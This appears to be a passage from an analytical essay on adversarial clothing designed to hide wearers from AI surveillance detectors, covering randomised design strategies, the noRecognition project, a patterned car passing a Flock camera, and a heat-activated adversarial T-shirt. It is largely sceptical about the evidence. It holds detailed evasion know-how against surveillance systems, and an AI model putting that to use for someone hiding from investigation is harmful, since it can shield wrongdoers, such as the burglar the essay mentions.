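In the invented game with two garments and two models, an evader who committed to one garment escaped detection only 5% of the time, because the operator could see the choice and install the matching model. The operator can't do that if the evader tosses a coin each morning. Suppose the evader picks at random among N designs and the operator's model is hardened against k of them. If a garment evades detection 5% of the time when the model is hardened against it and 75% of the time otherwise,

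average evasion rate = 5% × k/N + 75% × (1 − k/N)

With two designs and a model hardened against one of them, the evader averages 40%, whichever of the two models the operator installs and even if the operator has seen both garments in advance. The operator can also choose between the models at random, which limits the evader to 40% whatever the evader wears, so neither side gains from moving last.

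| Designs the evader owns | Designs the model is hardened against | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 5% |

A vendor can train on every design it knows, so ten published designs may be no better than one. Picking among them at random helps only if the vendor has missed some or can't build a model that resists all of them.

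Choosing an outfit at random also adds little if one outfit already works against most models. Zhang and colleagues filmed tests of four outfits against ten detectors. In those tests, always wearing the outfit made for three detectors at once guaranteed a success rate of at least 64.84%, whichever detector was used. Wearing it on about 85% of days, and the outfit made for the adversarially trained detector on the rest, would raise that minimum to about 66.6%. No other mix of the four outfits does better, so choosing at random gains less than two percentage points.

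At least until the vendor updates the model, switching designs can hurt an evader who needs to stay out of every log. Suppose the evader owns two designs and passes the camera on five days. The model is hardened against one design, which evades detection 5% of the time, while the other does so 75% of the time. Picking a design at random and keeping it gives a 12% chance of evading detection on all five days (½ × 0.75⁵ + ½ × 0.05⁵). Picking at random each morning gives only a 1% chance (0.4⁵), because the evader will almost certainly wear the wrong design at least once. Switching does help someone who only wants gaps in the record, because it lowers the chance that the camera logs all five visits from 39% to 8%.

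### Designs that fail together

The formula treats each design as separate, but training a model to resist one may also make it resist similar ones. Suppose the vendor trains on one of ten designs and the model also resists six others. The average evasion rate is then 26% instead of 68%. If the model resists all ten, having ten designs gives the evader no advantage over having one.

This could easily happen with designs made for ordinary detectors. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the adversarially trained detector resisted an outfit made for the ordinary detector, even though it hadn't been trained on that outfit, so it might well resist many such outfits. Designs can also be related because they come from the same program. Weckert writes on his website that he trained his shirt's pattern with the open-source system of Hu and colleagues. A vendor could use that system to generate many similar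 patterns without buying the shirt.

Designs made to fool different computer vision models are less likely to fail together, but a shopper can't tell from the prints which models the designers used.

### The price of staying ahead

Replacing expensive garments often is unrealistic for most people. A Cap_able sweater costs $450, according to The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, in which Rachele Didero accepts that the company's clothes can't protect people forever. If a vendor took 35 days to respond to each design, as in the invented cloud service described earlier, someone who always wanted a fresh one would have to buy about ten garments a year, at a total cost of around $4,500 for the sweaters or $770 for shirts at Weckert's price.

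Didero told Cone Magazine that Cap_able's earlier pieces had to be knitted to work, while its newer pattern works on printed fabric, which makes a T-shirt cheaper to produce. But a replacement garment also needs a design that the surveillance vendor hasn't trained on, and a shop that shows its whole range online can't guarantee that.

### The noRecognition project

Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project tries to supply designs that vendors haven't seen. According to *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026), he had the idea when he was considering going to a protest and worried that cameras could be used to list who attended. His home computer would have needed about seven years for the search for designs. Digital Sandbox KC, a regional programme for new technology companies, supported a larger machine that cut this to three months.

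The software starts with a picture of a person in plain clothes, replaces the clothes with a generated pattern and measures how the detector's response changes. If the detector still recognises the person, the software alters the pattern and tries again. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports 31.7 million such tests on eleven targets by August 2026. The project simulated the printing and filming, so all the scores are digital. It also had full access to the models' weights, which an evader facing an unfamiliar camera would not have.

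Assodigitale lists Flock's licence-plate readers, Axon body cameras and cameras that use Clearview AI's face recognition among the targets. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the research on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, instead lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. Most are well-known research models, including versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and one person detector comes from the software of a commercial camera. If this list is right, most of the tests used models similar to those in surveillance products, not the products themselves.

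The extracted detector is the most relevant target because someone has used it in a camera. The project's best pattern hid the person from it in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%), compared with a best result of 90% on YOLOv5. Assodigitale gives the threshold in the cited tests as 0.25, which is fairly demanding for the evader.

### How far to trust the 61.7%

If the 240 tests were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 68%, given chance alone. Choosing the best of many patterns can also inflate the measured rate. If 1,000 patterns each had a true evasion rate of 55% and were each tested 240 times, the highest score would be about 65%. According to hamradio.my, the project tests its patterns on people it did not use to design them, which is good practice. But if it also used those results to pick the best pattern, that pattern's score is probably too high. A new test of the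 chosen pattern would show whether it is.

Some of the effect may also come from covering the body. The project measures this by testing a plain black garment that covers the same area:

effect of the pattern = people missed in the patterned garment − people missed in the black garment

hamradio.my does not give the black garment's result for the extracted detector, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern. If a detector missed 65% of people in the pattern and 10% of those in black, for example, the pattern would account for 55 percentage points.

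A buyer may also get a different pattern from the one that scored 61.7%. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reports runs of 50 neck gaiters, 50 T-shirts and 50 sweatshirts, each garment carrying a pattern generated for one person. The project's crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by 31 August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

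Schneier writes that there is no reason to trust adversarial clothing without serious testing, and unique designs require much more testing. A tester needs about 100 independent trials to estimate one garment's evasion rate to within ten percentage points, so testing 150 unique garments that well would take about 15,000 trials.

### One pattern did not beat every model

Some reports suggest the project found a single successful pattern. Bitdefender writes that after 31 million attempts the system "had worked out a pattern" that avoided detection. Others describe many patterns but make broad claims about them. According to Cybercrime Magazine (2026), Swearingen says he can produce patterns on demand that hide people and vehicles from some of the most widely used cameras.

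The test results are more limited. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others. He is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that the project admits it has no pattern that reliably fools all eleven models.

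A pattern that works well against one model can be much less useful to someone who doesn't know which model a camera runs. In an invented example, a pattern evades one model 90% of the time and each of ten others 10% of the time. If the camera is equally likely to run any of the eleven, the wearer's chance of evasion is about 17%.

Most wearers also don't need to beat all eleven models on hamradio.my's list, because only five are person detectors and the other six are face models. A pattern that worked on all five person detectors would be a major advance for adversarial clothing, even if it had no effect on the face models.

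### The drive past a Flock camera

In the project's best-known physical test, a patterned Toyota Yaris drove past a Flock camera in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, during the Def Con security conference. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," according to Bitdefender, though he said the wheels had been a challenge.

Bitdefender adds that the camera's detection software "logged nothing", but outsiders can't confirm this because the alert logs are unpublished. Centrum.cz points out that the public evidence is one test on one camera, without the complete video or an independent audit.

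Even a fully documented success with the wrap would be little evidence that a T-shirt would work, because the wrap was much larger than any garment and hardly bent, and the detector's target was a vehicle. Such a success would still be valuable evidence that a computer-designed pattern can defeat a working commercial camera, which the 240 digital tests can't provide.

The camera may also have had many chances to detect the car. According to Townhall's *Hackers Reveal the Terrifying Truth About the Flock Surveillance State* (2026), quoting the analysis by WIRED and 404 Media, a stolen Flock camera took about 28 images of a typical passing vehicle and sometimes more than 100. If a pattern evaded detection in 95% of images and each result were independent of the others, it would evade detection in all 28 images only 24% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because successive images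 look alike.

### How long a worn design stays private

Keeping the strongest patterns offline, as Swearingen does, works only until someone wears one in public, where cameras record it.

A camera can record a pattern without the vendor noticing it. The stolen Flock camera sent only selected images to the company, and it handled about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day, according to Townhall, so nobody could look closely at every picture.

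Let d be the chance that a passing wearer's picture reaches the vendor, r the chance that someone there recognises the pattern in it, and n the number of times people wear the design past the vendor's cameras. Then

chance that the vendor has noticed the design = 1 − (1 − d × r)ⁿ

Suppose d is 25% and r is 1 in 10,000. One person who passes ten cameras a day for 100 days has about a 2% chance of exposing the design. If 50 people wear the same design for the same period, the chance is 71%. Unique pieces therefore stay private much longer than even a small run of identical ones.

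The vendor could raise r by running a patch finder or a second detector on the pictures it receives. An investigation would raise r much further, because a detective watching the recording of a burglary would notice the burglar's strange shirt. The design is therefore most likely to become known after an event like a burglary, when its wearer had the strongest reason to hide.

A vendor could also buy several noRecognition garments. This would expose only the patterns on them, but if the generator tends to produce similar patterns, training on a few dozen might protect the model against many that remain secret. hamradio.my describes the project as open source. If that includes the current generator, a vendor could produce as many similar patterns as it liked, and the project would gain much less from keeping its strongest patterns offline.

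The generator can probably keep producing patterns faster than people can test them. Swearingen told Wilmore in June that he found a new pattern every second that defeated some person detector. But he can't show as quickly that a pattern works on cloth, in front of a camera whose model he has never obtained.

### A T-shirt that reveals its pattern when heated

A garment that shows its pattern only when needed would give cameras and guards fewer chances to detect the pattern. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black T-shirt with a hidden pattern that appears when the wearer switches on a heater. The shirt is meant to work against both ordinary cameras and infrared ones, which record heat.

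A dye covers the shirt's printed pattern. It is black when cool and turns transparent at around 30 °C. When heating pads warm the shirt, the print starts to show after 30 seconds and is fully visible within 50. The shirt turns black again when it cools. The pads have irregular shapes, so they also form a pattern of warm areas in an infrared image.

Long and colleagues designed the two patterns one at a time. Their program tried many shapes on infrared images of people and kept those that hid the most people from a detector. It then kept the shape constant and optimised the colours inside it to fool a detector that works on ordinary images.

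The table gives attack success rates (ASR) at a threshold of 0.5 in digital tests where the patch covered at most 30% of the person's body. It also includes the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues and an earlier patch designed for infrared cameras for comparison.

| Detector | Ordinary images, new patch | Ordinary images, 2019 patch | Infrared images, new patch | Infrared images, earlier patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
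| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 34.6% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 31.4% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 29.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 25.2% | 80.2% | 65.8% |

The new patch did better than the older ones, but on ordinary images it failed about half the time. The results may also be slightly too favourable, because the team used the same two image collections to design its patches. An operator with both kinds of camera could log anyone detected by either one. If the two YOLOv5 detectors' results were independent, the wearer would evade both about 44% of the time (0.499 × 0.886).

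For the physical tests, the team put its ten most successful patches, each no larger than 50 by 50 centimetres, on extra-large T-shirts. It filmed people in rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street with a DJI drone's camera. The wearers escaped both kinds of detection at distances of up to 30 metres and angles of up to 35 degrees. Farther away, the print was too small and blurred to fool the ordinary detector, but the infrared pattern still worked.

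The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but the paper presents its physical results as example pictures, without giving the number of people or frames they represent. The only rates above 80% in the detailed results come from the digital infrared tests, so the abstract's figure is weak evidence that the shirt hides people from ordinary cameras.

### Heat, power and timing

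At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 70 metres in the 50 seconds the shirt takes to form its pattern. Someone who notices a camera 20 metres ahead will have passed it before the pattern is complete. So the wearer has to know in advance where the cameras are or keep the heater on, which loses much of the advantage of being able to switch the pattern on and off.

Battery power could limit how long the pads stay on, but the paper does not report how long a charge lasts. The pads can produce up to 0.4 watts per square centimetre. If they covered the whole 50-centimetre square and ran at full power, they would draw 1,000 watts and drain a portable 74-watt-hour battery in less than five minutes. Actual power use would be far lower, because the pads cover only part of the square and need to warm the cloth only slightly.

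A black shirt in summer sun could also reveal its pattern with the heater off, because the dye begins to clear at 28 °C and is fully transparent at 32 °C. The dye turns black again only after cooling to about 3 °C below the temperature at which it cleared. Long and colleagues note that they can adjust the dye's activation temperature. A higher one would prevent the pattern from showing by accident, but the heater would use more power and the shirt would feel hotter to wear.

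The dye's capsules are stable up to about 200 °C, well above the temperatures the heater produces. The paper reports no tests of washing or long-term wear, which would matter for a garment with electric pads, a controller and a battery.

The shirt mostly avoids standing out while its fabric is cool, because a guard has no reason to notice a black T-shirt. Kymberlee Price, who helps select talks for the Black Hat security conference, cites masks and infrared lamps as evasion methods that make people look ridiculous. A shirt that changes colour could be just as memorable to anyone who sees it happen. If a camera films the change, an investigator also learns that the person in black and the person in the pattern are the same.

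The artist Mac Pierce's Camera Shy Hoodie, described on bgfa.us, uses infrared lamps instead of a pattern. When the wearer turns them on, they blind nearby night-vision cameras. Training a detector on more images of people can't restore detail that the glare has destroyed. But the method only works on cameras that are sensitive to infrared light, and developers could easily train software to raise an alert when it detects a bright patch moving down the street.

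### Switching on a pattern or showing a new one

The heated T-shirt has only one adversarial pattern. Once a vendor has successfully trained its detector on that pattern, the detector can find the wearer whether the shirt is black or patterned. The wearer can delay this by using the switch to limit how often cameras record the pattern, but the switch can't make the pattern work again afterwards. A replacement needs a new print and probably new heating pads, so it would cost more than replacing an ordinary printed shirt.

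A wearable display could show a different pattern after each update. If a vendor takes 35 days to counter each new design, someone who replaces a printed shirt every 90 days wears an uncountered design 39% of the time. Someone who loads a new pattern every week could always wear an uncountered one, provided that each new pattern works on the latest model and isn't too similar to an old one.

The display would have to cover enough of the body, bend as the wearer moves, and stay visible in sunlight without glowing at night. Like the 2019 cardboard patch, a rigid screen on the chest would be hardly visible to cameras at the side. Electronic paper, used in e-book readers, draws power mainly when the picture changes, so it would need a smaller battery than a light-emitting panel. Either kind of display would probably be harder to wash and more expensive to replace than a T-shirt.

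Loading another pattern takes seconds, but that doesn't help if the designer has no pattern that works on the camera's model.

Changing the pattern while walking past a camera would probably make the wearer more likely to be detected. If a display alternates between two designs, the model is hardened against one of them, and the camera takes 28 images, about 14 would show that design. A single detection may be enough to log the wearer. Picking one design at random and showing it throughout would give the wearer a 50% chance of never displaying the design the model is hardened against.

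A display connected to a private pattern generator could show a new pattern each day. The vendor would gain little from training on any one pattern and would have to find something the patterns had in common. The wearer would still not know whether any of the patterns worked.
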